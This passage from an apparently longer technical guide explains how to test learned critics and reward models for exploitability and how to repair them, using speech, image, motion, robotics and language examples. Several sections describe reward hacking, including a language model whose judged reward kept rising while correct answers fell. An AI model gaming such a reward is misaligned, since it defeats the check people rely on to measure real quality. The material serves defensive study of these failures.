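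In a preliminary test of this kind, the MotionCritic team used the critic to score real motions from the AMASS collection and noisy versions of them. *Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions* reports that the critic reliably ranked the originals higher, but that its scores changed steeply close to natural motion. The team described the energy landscape as bumpy and called this a "double-edged sword", because sensitivity to small flaws helps with ranking but makes optimisation harder.

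A score can drop steeply even when the surface is smooth. Independent noise in every frame makes a body jitter, which the annotators' instructions listed as a fault, so people might lower their ratings just as sharply. The ratio of score change to noise size helps to distinguish bumps from justified steepness. On a smooth slope, halving a small amount of noise halves the change in score, so the ratio stays constant. On a bumpy surface, the ratio rises as the noise shrinks, until the noise is smaller than the bumps.

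For the earlier example of a bumpy critic, $C(x) = x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$, adding normally distributed noise at random points gives these ratios, using the root-mean-square change in score:

| Standard deviation of noise | Score change divided by noise |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 0.01 | 1.4 |
| 0.001 | 6.4 |
| 0.0001 | 7.1 |

The largest noise gives a slope of almost exactly 1, the true value. The bumps become obvious only when the noise is a hundred times smaller, so a test that uses only visible noise can miss them. The MotionCritic analysis does not report this ratio. It shows that the score is steep near natural motion, but not how much of the steepness comes from bumps.

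The critic should also give nearly the same score after changes that do not affect quality. For motion, one could test this by turning the whole movement to face another direction or by swapping left and right. Singh and colleagues flipped both photographs in each pair horizontally, which reversed the median metric's choice in 7% of pairs and the worst metric's in 31%. Halving the size of both images reversed 27% of the median metric's choices, although some of those reversals may be legitimate because smaller images show less detail.

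Conversely, the score should fall after edits that people clearly dislike. In a study with 20 raters, Singh and colleagues repeatedly increased the saturation, sharpness and local contrast of 32 photographs. After 20 rounds, only 1% of votes favoured the edited version over the raw photograph, but UCIQE, a widely used hand-written formula, scored the edited version higher every time. Edits like these are easy to make and don't require the critic's gradient.

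### Raising the score directly

Random noise rarely points along the critic's gradient, so it can miss faults that an optimiser would find. A motion in MotionCritic's format consists of 4,500 numbers, 75 for each of its 60 frames, so a small step along the gradient changes the score about $\sqrt{4500} \approx 67$ times as much as a typical random step of the same length.

You can test for this by freezing the critic and changing the sample itself, following the gradient of the score for a few hundred steps. Rounding can erase tiny changes, so the sample should be scored again after it is saved in its final format. The results to record are the rise in the critic's score, the change in the score of a second critic that played no part in the optimisation, and people's blind comparisons of the changed samples with the originals. A large rise in the first critic's score is a bad result if the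 second critic's score does not also rise and people do not prefer the changed samples.

Ochiai, Delcroix and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Predicted MOS Scores, Not Perceived Quality*, carried out this test on enhanced speech. They took 1,023 recordings processed by each of seven systems, six of them finalists in the URGENT 2026 speech-enhancement challenge and the seventh its baseline. Their four critics, DNSMOS, NISQA, UTMOS and SCOREQ, predict a mean opinion score, the average rating listeners would give on a scale from 1 to 5. To each processed recording $\hat x$ they added a signal $z$, which they adjusted over 500 gradient steps to minimise

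$$(1-\lambda)\,D(\hat x + z,\ \hat x)\;-\;\frac{\lambda}{4}\sum_{m=1}^{4} C_m(\hat x + z)$$

Here $D$ measures the difference from the unmodified recording, $C_m$ is the score from critic $m$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between keeping changes to the recording small and raising the scores. The table shows the results for baird, the only system whose recordings listeners heard at both settings of $\lambda$.

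| Measure | Original score | Change at $\lambda = 0.005$ | Change at $\lambda = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNSMOS | 2.96 | +0.49 | +0.71 |
| NISQA | 3.11 | +1.31 | +1.99 |
| UTMOS | 2.30 | +0.14 | +0.49 |
| SCOREQ | 3.24 | +0.14 | +0.30 |
| Distill-MOS (unseen critic) | 3.28 | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| PESQ (comparison with clean speech) | 2.72 | −0.01 | −0.11 |
| Listeners' rating, out of 100 | | −0.22 | −1.20 |

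The other systems followed the same pattern. The four critic scores that were optimised together all rose for every system at both settings, but the score from a fifth critic, Distill-MOS, never changed by more than 0.03.

For the listening test, Ochiai and colleagues drew 10 recordings at random. Twelve people rated the versions of each recording side by side from 0 to 100. The team excluded one listener who often marked down the hidden clean recording. Listeners also rated modified speech from a second system, RICK2000, at the smaller $\lambda$, scoring it 0.65 points below the original. None of the three changes was statistically significant.

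A small test can miss a real effect, so a non-significant result does not show that nothing changed. The team therefore calculated the smallest range around zero within which they could place each change at the 5% level. The range was ±1.8 points for baird at the smaller $\lambda$, ±4.3 points for baird at the larger $\lambda$, and ±2.2 points for RICK2000. All three observed changes were negative, so the 95% confidence intervals limit improvement more tightly, to at most 2.6 points in any condition.

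The test could detect a real difference, since the same listeners rated the unmodified RICK2000 speech 8.48 points above baird's. Yet across all recordings, the two systems' averages on the four optimised scores differ by only about 0.01. The stronger optimisation raised baird's average by 0.87, but listeners heard no improvement.

Such optimisation can also change a competition's rankings. The team replaced one system's entry at a time with its optimised version and recalculated the challenge's leaderboard of 24 entries. The baseline rose from 13th place to 7th at the smaller $\lambda$ and to 6th at the larger one. The top six went on to a listening test, so the baseline would have qualified at the larger $\lambda$. RICK2000 rose from 6th to 3rd at the smaller $\lambda$.

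The listening test is a limited guide to tuning because it covered only 10 English recordings, and its statistical analysis does not include the uncertainty from choosing those 10. The test shows that the critics reward changes that do not help listeners, but it does not show that every larger change would also fail, because the penalty $D$ kept every signal close to the original.

The team changed each signal directly and did not retrain a generator. A generator uses one set of parameters for all its inputs, so it may be unable to reproduce the changes that fool a critic. Tuning against a critic that fails this test is therefore risky, but it may still work. MotionCritic's score is steep and bumpy, yet raters judged that it improved a generator's motion.

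#### Checking the unseen critic

An unseen critic is useful only if it does not share the weaknesses of the one being tested. Singh and colleagues attacked five image metrics with ten gradient steps, changing each colour value by at most 2 levels out of 255. In all 150 scenes, this raised the raw photograph's score above that of the enhancement people liked best. They then tested whether a stronger attack on one metric, RALI, also raised scores on another, MUSIQ. After the attack, the raw photograph had a higher MUSIQ score than people's favourite in 61% of scenes, up from 33% before. A rise in a second critic's score can therefore also be an error, and only people can settle whether the samples improved.

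#### Bumps or a consistent error?

Longer optimisation can show which flaws a critic fails to penalise. Ding and colleagues tried to recover a photograph from either random noise or a compressed copy by optimising each of 17 measures. Every measure's score improved substantially, but many of the final images looked worse than the starting ones. They attribute this to measures that discard information, since these can give a distorted image the same score as the original.

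Repeating the ascent from several starting points helps explain a failure. If the runs end at very different scores, they are probably getting stuck at local maxima. If they all end at similarly high scores and the samples look bad, the critic consistently overrates a certain kind of sample.

*HoOPOE* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports a consistent error of this kind in CVVDP, a measure of visible differences between images or videos, when it was used to optimise holograms. The loss surface had many local minima, but runs that ended in different minima reached similarly good scores. One image optimised for CVVDP scored more than 1 point above an image the team considered better looking. On CVVDP's scale, a 1-point lead means about 75% of viewers should prefer the higher-scoring image.

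A critic that fails in this way can still be useful for choosing among a few options. Chen and colleagues used CVVDP to select 12 weights for a simpler loss over 1,300 trials. Tuning 12 weights leaves far less room to exploit CVVDP than optimising millions of pixels does. The full version of the new loss also had weights for changes over time, which people had selected. On average, people preferred holograms made with this version to those made with the next-best loss 68% of the time.

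### Comparing gradients

Three checks on the critic's gradients need no new ratings. The first measures the length of the gradient of the critic's score for each of a few hundred samples. The second adds noise too small for people to notice and measures the cosine similarity between the gradients before and after, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The third compares the gradients of two critics trained separately on the same data.

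Very uneven gradient lengths are a bad sign because a few samples can dominate an update. If one gradient in a batch of 64 is 100 times as long as each of the others, it accounts for 61% of the batch's summed gradient lengths. Ding and colleagues had to limit the gradient's length and lower the learning rate to train networks on VSI and a similar measure, FSIM.

A gradient whose direction changes under invisible noise is unreliable, even if its length is steady. Suppose the bumpy critic above scores each of a sample's many coordinates and adds up the scores. With noise of 0.0001 per coordinate, the cosine similarity between the gradients before and after adding the noise is 0.995. It falls to 0.61 at 0.001 and 0.02 at 0.01, although the true gradient is the same everywhere.

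The similarity between two critics' gradients can also give a rough estimate of how well either one matches the true gradient. Suppose each critic's gradient is the true gradient $g$ plus an error, and the errors have the same length and are at right angles to $g$ and to each other. The cosine similarity between the critics is then

$$a = \frac{\|g\|^2}{\|g\|^2 + \|e\|^2}$$

where $\|e\|$ is the length of the error, and each critic's similarity to the true gradient is $\sqrt a$. If the two critics agree at 0.25, each agrees with the truth at about 0.5. This estimate is usually optimistic, because critics trained on the same ratings tend to share some errors.

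Repeating all these comparisons on the gradients with respect to the generator's parameters makes them more informative, because it filters out disagreement about changes the generator cannot make.

Another test is to optimise for one critic and see how other critics' scores change. When Ochiai and colleagues optimised the baseline's speech for DNSMOS alone, DNSMOS rose by 0.68 at the smaller $\lambda$, while the other three scores changed by between −0.03 and 0. At the larger $\lambda$, DNSMOS rose by 0.88 and the others fell by up to 0.17. Optimising for all four together raised every score without improving the speech, so agreement among critics is weak evidence of improvement if the speech was optimised for all of them.

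### What to do with the results

These studies do not establish pass marks, so the decisions below are practical judgements.

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| Accuracy falls sharply on the new generator's samples | Collect ratings of its samples and retrain the critic before going further |
| Ranking is accurate, but changes people cannot notice move the score a lot | Smooth the critic before backpropagating through it |
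| Direct ascent raises the score, but people notice no improvement | Do not use the raw gradient; try the critic for choosing among finished samples or a few settings |
| Direct ascent raises the score and makes samples worse | Have people rate those samples and add them to the critic's training data |
| Gradients change direction under tiny noise or between critics | Repair the critic or use a method that needs only its scores |
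| All results are good | Start with a short tuning run and have people compare its checkpoints |

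## Making a critic smoother and harder to exploit

A critic that fails the tests may have a bumpy score, or it may consistently overrate some kind of bad sample. Smoothing helps with the bumps, but a smooth critic can overrate bad samples just as much as a bumpy one. Fixing that requires new ratings or a deliberately cautious score.

### Limiting the slope

The simplest smoothness condition caps how fast the score can change. A critic is Lipschitz with constant $K$ if

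$$|C(x_1) - C(x_2)| \le K\,\|x_1 - x_2\|$$

for every pair of samples, so its gradient is never longer than $K$. As Rosca and colleagues describe, two ways of imposing such a limit became standard in training GANs.

A gradient penalty adds a term to the critic's training loss:

$$\lambda\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{reg}}}\Big(\|\nabla_x C(x)\|^2 - K^2\Big)^2$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength and $p_{\text{reg}}$ determines the points where it applies. These can be real samples, points near them or, in GANs, random points on the lines between real and generated samples. The penalty pushes the length of the critic's gradient at these points towards $K$. Setting $K = 0$ therefore flattens the critic, while a positive $K$ also steepens flat regions.

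Spectral normalisation builds the limit into the network. A linear layer with weights $W$ can stretch the distance between two inputs by a factor of at most $\|W\|_2$, the largest singular value of $W$. Replacing the weights with $W/\|W\|_2$ therefore stops the layer from stretching distances. The usual activation functions do not stretch them either, so the whole network has a $K$ of at most 1. Fu and colleagues used this on the MetricGAN critic so that a small change in a spectrogram could not change the score much. In preliminary tests, it made the critic's training more stable.

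In some GANs, the limit is part of the definition of what the discriminator measures. The Wasserstein distance between real and generated data is the largest difference in average score that any function with $K = 1$ can produce. Without the limit, there would be no maximum, because multiplying the scores by 10 would make the difference ten times as large. Choosing a different $K$ only rescales the distance.

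Limiting the slope of a critic that models human preference can prevent it from reproducing the raters' choices. Suppose 95% of raters prefer one of two motions that lie 0.1 apart. The Bradley-Terry model needs a score gap of 2.94 to match this, which requires a slope of at least 29. With a slope limit of $K = 1$, the gap can be at most 0.1, so the critic can predict that at most 52.5% of raters will prefer that motion.

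Rosca and colleagues show the same effect on a toy problem, separating two interlocking crescents of points. A four-layer network fitted the data badly with spectral normalisation but well with a gradient penalty. Raising $K$ to 10 or rescaling the data gave the spectrally normalised network a much better fit. Limits on single layers also restrict the whole network more than they appear to. If one layer multiplies two coordinates by 1 and 0.1 and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 1, each layer has a largest singular value of 1, but together they shrink both coordinates to a tenth of their size.

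A strict slope limit does not remove bumps from the critic's score. The critic $C(x) = 0.1x + 0.0009\sin(1000x)$ has a slope between −0.8 and 1, so it satisfies a slope limit of $K = 1$. If true quality rises with $x$, the critic's gradient still points the wrong way at 46% of points. A small error in the score guarantees a small error in the gradient only if the error's curvature is also limited.

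### Controlling the curvature

The most direct comparison of these methods is in a reinforcement learning paper, *Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field for Policy Smoothness in Actor-Critic Methods* (Lee, Kwak and colleagues, 2026). Its critic $Q(s,a)$ predicts the future reward of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a policy learns to choose actions by following the critic's gradient with respect to $a$. The state corresponds to the request given to a generator, and the action to the sample. The goal was to reduce jitter, meaning rapid back-and-forth changes in the actions of simulated robots.

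They added each method to TD3, a standard algorithm from 2018, and trained policies to land a spacecraft and to walk on two legs. Return is the total reward, and a lower jitter score means smoother actions.

| Critic training | Return, lander | Return, walker | Jitter, lander | Jitter, walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 alone | 228 | 4,834 | 1.81 | 1.99 |
| Spectral normalisation | −970 | 14 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
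| Gradient penalty | 202 | 5,011 | 2.18 | 1.66 |
| PAVE | 264 | 5,563 | 0.54 | 1.27 |

Spectral normalisation removed the jitter because the policy collapsed into almost constant actions. The collapse may have the same cause as with the crescents, since rewards in these tasks add up to hundreds or thousands, and a network with $K = 1$ may be unable to represent differences that large. Lee and colleagues report only one setting for spectral normalisation, so a looser limit might have worked. They also tried the gradient penalty at weights from 0.01 to 10, and no reported weight reduced jitter on the lander. On the walker, the largest weight cut jitter to 0.49 but also cut the return to 484.

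Their explanation starts from the critic's preferred action, $a^*(s)$, where the slope with respect to the action is zero. For a single action dimension, differentiating that condition with respect to the state gives

$$\frac{da^*}{ds} = -\,\frac{\partial^2 Q/\partial s\,\partial a}{\partial^2 Q/\partial a^2}$$

If the numerator is at most $M$ and the peak's curvature is at least $\mu$, both in absolute value, the preferred action moves at most $M/\mu$ times as far as the state. A small change in the state can move it a long way if the gradient changes quickly with the state or the peak is nearly flat. Multiplying the critic by 0.01 makes every slope gentler, but it shrinks $M$ and $\mu$ by the same factor, so the preferred action is as unstable as before.

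PAVE, the method Lee and colleagues propose, therefore adds three terms to the critic's loss. One penalises the change in the action gradient when small random noise $\epsilon$ shifts the state:

$$\|\nabla_a Q(s+\epsilon, a) - \nabla_a Q(s,a)\|^2$$

Another does the same for the change from one state to the next. The last penalises the critic wherever its score does not curve downwards sharply enough around an action.

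With TD3, PAVE gave the least jitter on all six tasks and kept or improved the return on five. In the pendulum task, the gradient turned by more than 90 degrees between consecutive moments 25.4% of the time without PAVE and 2.3% with it. Training with PAVE took up to 1.38 times as long. The evidence that all three terms are necessary is mixed. On the walker, the two gradient terms alone cut jitter from 1.99 to 1.50 in one set of runs, but raised it from 1.83 to 2.10 in another set on different hardware.

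*POISE* (2026) combines gradient change and curvature in a single penalty. Near a peak with curvature $b$, a change of $u$ in the slope moves the peak by $u/b$, and staying at the old action then costs

$$\tfrac12\, b\left(\frac{u}{b}\right)^2 = \frac{u^2}{2b}$$

With $u = 1$ and $b = 10$, the peak moves by 0.1, and staying at the old peak gives a score 0.05 below the new one. With $b = 0.1$, the peak moves by 10 and the gap in score is 5. PAVE's gradient terms penalise both cases equally, whereas POISE penalises $u^2/b$. For several action dimensions this becomes $u^\top B^{-1}u$, where $B$ is the negated matrix of second derivatives. Where the critic curves upward, POISE uses the curvature's absolute value, with a floor to avoid dividing by zero.

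On the same six tasks, POISE reduced jitter by a factor of 5.9 on average, compared with 2.2 for PAVE in the same experiment. The return rose by 14% on one task and fell by 11% on another. The smoothest policy did not always have the highest return. On the walker task, PAVE's return was 5,501 and POISE's was 4,503.

Neither method's experiments involved a critic of human preference. POISE needs the whole matrix $B$, which is manageable for the eight or fewer action dimensions in its tests. For a motion of 4,500 numbers, $B$ would have more than 20 million entries. PAVE's terms avoid the full matrix. One could adapt its first term to a critic like MotionCritic by penalising

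$$\|\nabla C(x+\epsilon) - \nabla C(x)\|^2$$

For small noise, this penalty is proportional to the squared curvature of the score. It would also reduce the sharp drops in score that real flaws should cause, so anyone using it should watch ranking accuracy while increasing its weight.

### Averaging over noise

It is also possible to smooth a finished critic without retraining it, by averaging its score over noisy copies of the sample:

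$$C_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,I)}\big[C(x+\sigma\epsilon)\big]$$

For the earlier bumpy critic, $C(x) = x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$, averaging multiplies the height of the bumps by $e^{-(1000\sigma)^2/2}$. With $\sigma = 0.001$, the slope still ranges from −5.1 to 7.1. With $\sigma = 0.003$, about half the distance between neighbouring peaks, the slope stays between 0.89 and 1.11.

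In practice, the gradient is averaged over a limited number of noisy copies. Averaging over 100 copies reduces its standard deviation around the true slope of 1 from about 7 to 0.7, but the average still has the wrong sign about 8% of the time. Drawing fresh noise at every training step lets some of these errors cancel over the run.

Noise that is too wide erases real detail. If quality drops at a slope of 10 over a distance of 0.1, averaging the critic's score over noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ reduces the steepest slope to 3.8. Averaging also does not correct overrated regions that are broader than the noise, and it relies on the critic's scores for noisy samples, which may be unlike anything in the critic's training data.

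Kim, Ki and colleagues (2026), in *Score-Based One-step MeanFlow Policy Optimization*, vary the width of the noise. Their policy learns to turn random noise into an action, much as a diffusion model does, and the critic that guides it gets heavy smoothing for noisy actions and light smoothing for nearly finished ones. They estimate the gradient from $n$ noisy copies $x_i$ as

$$\nabla_x \log \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\alpha C(x_i)}$$

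The method weights each copy's gradient by $e^{\alpha C(x_i)}$. If $\alpha$ is large, the highest-scoring copy dominates, and that may be the one the critic overrates most. In a two-dimensional test, adding random errors to the critic had little effect on the resulting directions. On robot tasks, using few copies made training erratic and sometimes caused it to collapse. The benefit of extra copies levelled off, and Kim and colleagues settled on 100. They acknowledge that the quality of the critic still limits the result.

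TD3 had already used noise to smooth the critic. A TD3 critic learns partly from its own estimate of the next action's value, and the algorithm adds a little random noise to that action so that similar actions get similar targets. This did not smooth the critic enough in the experiments by Lee and colleagues, whose comparison critics all used TD3. On a four-legged robot, the TD3 critic's gradient turned by more than 90 degrees in 36% of steps, and PAVE reduced this only to 33%.

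### Learning an energy by denoising

A critic trained only on finished samples can't reliably score very bad ones. *Noise-Conditioned Energy-Based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (Diwan, Urain and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a network on recorded human movement with many levels of added noise, then uses the network's output as the reward for a simulated humanoid. The method needs no preference ratings.

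Training the network takes three steps, repeated many times:

1. Take a short transition $x$ between two moments in a recording, and pick a noise level $\sigma$ at random from a fixed sequence that runs from wide to narrow.
2. Add Gaussian noise of that size to get $x'$.
3. Adjust the network $e$ so that its gradient at $x'$ points back to $x$.

The loss for the last step is

$$\Big\|\nabla_{x'}\,e(x',\sigma) - \frac{x - x'}{\sigma^2}\Big\|^2$$

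With this sign, a higher $e$ means closer to the recordings, as Diwan and colleagues choose for the reward. (Their printed formula omits the square, which the standard denoising loss includes.)

Many originals could have produced the same $x'$, so the network learns the average direction back. If the recordings contained only the point 0, the result would be $e = -x'^2/2\sigma^2$, a smooth hill whose slope leads back to the data from any distance. With a real network, the slope is reliable only as far out as the training noise reached, so the widest noise has to cover the worst motions that an untrained policy is likely to produce.

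Diwan and colleagues then freeze the network and train the humanoid's policy with PPO. They begin with the widest noise level and record the policy's average reward. If the average later rises by more than a set fraction, they switch to the next narrower level, and if it falls by as much, they switch back, a procedure they call annealing. The rule divides the new average by the old one, so it works only if the averages are positive. A rise from −10 to −8, for example, would count as a 20% fall. Denoising does not guarantee positive averages, because it determines the slopes of $e$ but not its zero point.

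To learn many noise levels from little data, Diwan and colleagues use one network for all of them and set $e(x,\sigma) = e(x)/\sigma$. Changing the noise level during annealing therefore multiplies every reward by the same number and cannot change which of two motions scores higher. It can still affect training, because a later step squashes the rewards into a fixed range. The unchanged ranking may be why annealing made little difference to the error in the humanoid's poses for walking (0.51 with annealing, 0.49 without) and running (0.62 either way). For a martial-arts crane pose, the error was 0.94 with annealing and 1.38 without, but the runs without it varied widely.

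The main comparison was with Adversarial Motion Priors (AMP), which trains a discriminator alongside the policy. In the table, the smoothness gap is the difference between the humanoid's and the recordings' scores on a standard smoothness measure. Lower is better in all four result columns.

| Movement | Recorded clips | Pose error, NEAR | Pose error, AMP | Smoothness gap, NEAR | Smoothness gap, AMP |
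|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 74 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 2.12 | 3.38 |
| Running | 26 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 3.45 | 5.92 |
| Left punch | 19 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 5.14 | 8.20 |
| Crane pose | 3 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 5.68 | 4.18 |
| Mummy walk | 1 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.01 | 9.13 |
| Spin kick | 1 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 2.20 | 0.23 |

NEAR was closer to the recordings' smoothness on four movements, but AMP had the lower pose error on four and tied on one. NEAR's pose error was worst relative to AMP's on the two movements with a single clip. Diwan and colleagues attribute this to learning a whole distribution, which takes more data than training a discriminator to tell two sets apart. They also found that the reward often dropped suddenly when training switched to a narrower noise level.

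A smooth and stationary reward was therefore no clear improvement over adversarial training. But PPO uses only the scores, so the experiment does not test how much smooth gradients would help with backpropagation. NEAR also rewards likeness to the recordings, which may differ from what people prefer, since MotionCritic's raters often preferred generated motions to real ones. With a preference critic, NEAR may be most useful as a second loss term that pulls samples back towards the region the critic was trained on, though these experiments did not try that.

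### Retraining on the generator's own samples

Smoothing cannot supply information that the critic never had. MetricGAN supplies it by retraining the critic in every round on the PESQ scores of the generator's latest output. If the generator $G$ enhances noisy recordings $x$ with clean versions $y$, and $P$ is the PESQ score rescaled so that the best is 1, the critic $D$ trains to minimise

$$\big(D(y,y) - 1\big)^2 + \big(D(G(x),y) - P(G(x),y)\big)^2$$

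and the generator trains to minimise $(D(G(x),y) - 1)^2$. The critic's loss includes clean speech to fix the top of the scale. In a later version called MetricGAN+, the critic also learns the scores of unprocessed noisy speech, according to *MetricGAN-U* (2021). Together with other changes, this raised the average PESQ on a standard test set from 2.86 to 3.15, as Fu and colleagues report.

Retraining the critic works only if the generator doesn't move too far between rounds. In the earlier extrapolation example, true quality was $x - x^2/2$ but the critic's score was a straight line. Suppose we refit the line at the generator's current position after every round. If the generator moves by half the line's slope each time, it goes from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, and settles at 1, where true quality is highest. If it moves by three times the slope, it jumps to 3, then −3, then 9.

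A retrained critic also cannot be better than its labels. When Fu and colleagues trained MetricGAN on STOI, a formula for intelligibility, its average PESQ was 2.03, the same as with a conventional loss.

Even a round of human rating a tenth the size of MotionCritic's dataset would need about 1,750 new choices. Raters should compare the new samples with older ones as well as with each other. If they only compare new samples with each other, the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't fix the new samples' scores relative to those of the old ones. The critic could then learn which new samples are best while still overrating all of them.

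### Ensembles and disagreement

Training several critics gives some warning of errors without new ratings. One can average their scores, take the lowest, or subtract a multiple of their disagreement:

$$\bar C(x) - \beta\, s(x)$$

where $\bar C$ is the mean score, $s$ the standard deviation across critics and $\beta$ the degree of caution. TD3 uses the lower of two critics' estimates for a similar reason.

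Critics trained on the Bradley-Terry loss need their scores aligned before the minimum is taken, because each critic has an arbitrary zero. If one critic's scores lie around 100 and another's around 0, the second always gives the minimum. Subtracting each critic's average score on a shared set of samples corrects this. If the critics were trained only on comparisons between answers to the same prompt, the subtraction has to be done separately for each prompt.

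An ensemble removes only the errors that its members do not share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) separates these from the common errors, which remain exploitable after averaging. Suppose each critic's error is a common part $c$ plus an independent part $u$. The variance of the error in the average of $m$ critics is

$$\mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{m}$$

Suppose a critic's score is the sum of true quality, an error shared by all critics, and an error specific to that critic. Quality has a variance of 1 and each error a variance of 0.5, and all three are independent and normal. With one critic, quality accounts for half of a high score on average. Averaging five critics raises this to 62.5%, but even an unlimited number would raise it only to 66.7%, because the shared error remains. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement does not remove the shared error either,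 because it does not make the critics disagree.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested ensembles of reward models for language. The ensembles worked better than single models, both in reinforcement learning and in choosing among finished answers. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately generalised better than those whose members shared a pretrained network and differed only in fine-tuning. But some kinds of reward hacking persisted because every member made similar errors.

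More recent work found the same limit. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model learned to solve school mathematics problems using other models' judgements of its solutions instead of the correct answers. Using several evaluators made the reward smoother over training than using one, but with extended training the ensemble's reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

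Pretraining several large models is usually too expensive. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews cheaper alternatives, including one shared network with several output layers, separate sets of small added weights (LoRA), and a single model made by averaging the parameters of several. It cites a comparison in which LoRA ensembles resisted reward hacking better than ensembles that differed only in their output layers. Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest caution with all of these methods, because critics that share most of their parameters are likely to share more of their errors.

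### Conservative training

One can also search for samples the critic overrates and train the critic to score them lower. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) developed this method for problems such as designing robot bodies and proteins, where an engineer has a fixed set of measured designs and cannot test new ones. A network $f$ learns to predict the measured value $y$ of a design $x$, and an optimiser then looks for a design with a higher predicted value.

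At each training step, they start from designs in the dataset and follow the gradient of $f$ uphill for 50 steps. With $\mathcal D$ for the dataset and $\mu$ for the distribution of designs where this search ends, the loss is

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\big(f(x)-y\big)^2 + \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}[f(x)]\Big)$$

The added term lowers predictions where the search ends and raises them on the data. If the network could set each design's prediction separately, the minimum would be at

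$$f(x) = y + \alpha\left(1 - \frac{\mu(x)}{\mathcal D(x)}\right)$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the prediction is 2 points below the measured value for a design that makes up 1% of the data but 5% of the search results, and half a point above it for a design the search never reaches. If a design has no measurements, the loss lowers its prediction until the search no longer ends there.

If $\alpha$ is too small, errors remain, and if it is too large, the optimiser cannot move away from the data. Trabucco and colleagues adjust $\alpha$ automatically to keep the difference between the two averages below a set limit. They prove that, under assumptions about the network and the smoothness of the true function, a large enough $\alpha$ keeps the average prediction at the end of the search no higher than the average true value. The final optimisation also takes 50 steps, to stay within the region this training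 covered.

They compared the methods on seven tasks, scoring each method by the true value of the best of its 128 proposed designs. On a normalised scale, the conservative model averaged 0.985. Following the gradient of an ordinary model averaged 0.750, and following the gradient of an ensemble averaged 0.829 using the minimum of its predictions and 0.852 using the mean. On the task of designing a four-legged robot's body, the best design in the dataset scored 0.565. The best proposal scored 0.293 with the ordinary model, 0.479 with the ensemble minimum and 0.445 with the ensemble mean, so optimising against any of these was worse than keeping the best existing design. On the three tasks with discrete designs, such as DNA sequences, the conservative model had no clear advantage over the ordinary one.

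Trabucco and colleagues argue that smoothing may fail when the true function itself changes sharply. Their method avoids this problem because it lowers the score in particular places instead of limiting its slope everywhere.

The same term could be added to a preference critic's loss. It depends only on a difference between average scores, so the arbitrary zero point of the critic's scale cancels. The term treats every sample found by the search as worse than the originals, although no person has compared them. If some of those samples are better, the critic learns to score improvements too low. Having people rate a few of them would show how often this happens. A long tuning run can also move a generator much further than 50 gradient steps, into regions where the critic has not been trained to give low scores.

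### Choosing a repair

Averaging the critic's score over noise is the easiest fix to try, because it uses the existing critic. If direct ascent on the smoothed score still finds bad samples with high scores, the critic needs training on ratings of those samples. Ensembles and conservative training are most useful when more ratings are unavailable or too slow to collect.

| Repair | What it needs | Main cost | What it leaves unfixed |
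|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | A strength, and a choice of where to apply it | Extra gradients during critic training | Fine bumps and consistent overrating |
| Spectral normalisation | A slope limit that suits the scale of the scores | Little computation, but it can erase the signal | Fine bumps and consistent overrating |
| Curvature penalties (PAVE, POISE) | A critic with usable second derivatives | Slower training; POISE also needs a full matrix | Consistent overrating |
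| Averaging over noise | Noise wider than the bumps but narrower than real detail | Up to 100 or so critic evaluations per sample | Errors broader than the noise |
| Denoising-trained energy (NEAR) | A good collection of real samples | A second network | Differences in preference among realistic samples |
| Retraining on new samples | Labels for the generator's latest output | A round of rating for each update | Errors in the labels, and samples beyond the latest round |
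| Ensemble | Critics with different errors and aligned zero points | Training and running several networks | Errors that the critics share |
| Conservative training | A search for overrated samples | Dozens of extra gradient steps per training step | Overrating beyond the search's reach; it may also penalise real improvements |

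## Choosing how the critic's score reaches the generator

A critic whose gradient is still unreliable after repair can still be useful, because several ways of improving a generator's output need only the critic's scores. Backpropagation works well only if the score has the right slope at the generator's samples. A policy gradient works if the scores are right on average over a neighbourhood, and best-of-$n$ works if the critic ranks the top few samples correctly. Score-only methods usually need many more samples, and none of them corrects a critic that consistently overrates bad samples.

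### Backpropagation through the denoising steps

Image researchers worked out the main variants of backpropagation in 2023. *ImageReward* (2023) introduced ReFL along with a critic trained on 137,000 expert comparisons. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, proposed DRaFT, and Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, proposed AlignProp. All three methods follow the same outline:

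1. Draw a prompt and random noise, and start denoising without recording gradients.
2. From a chosen step onwards, record them.
3. Score the resulting image with the frozen critic.
4. Follow the critic's gradient back through the recorded steps and update the generator.

ReFL stops at a random late step and jumps straight to an estimate of the finished image, as the MotionCritic team later did. DRaFT completes the denoising and records either all 50 steps or only the last $K$. AlignProp draws the number of recorded steps at random between 0 and 50. (The published pseudocode for DRaFT subtracts the gradient of the score, which would lower it. The text describes gradient ascent.)

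Recording every step of Stable Diffusion, the open image generator used in these experiments, would take about a terabyte of memory per image. Prabhudesai and colleagues reduced this to 15 gigabytes by training only small added weights (LoRA) and by storing part of the calculation and recomputing the rest.

Clark and colleagues found that a longer chain did not help when they tuned Stable Diffusion on HPSv2, a critic trained on people's choices between images. They measured the HPSv2 score on new prompts.

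| Method | Steps the gradient passes through | HPSv2 score |
|---|---|---|
| No tuning | | 0.2695 |
| DRaFT | 50 | 0.3033 |
| DRaFT-30 | 30 | 0.3116 |
| DRaFT-10 | 10 | 0.3431 |
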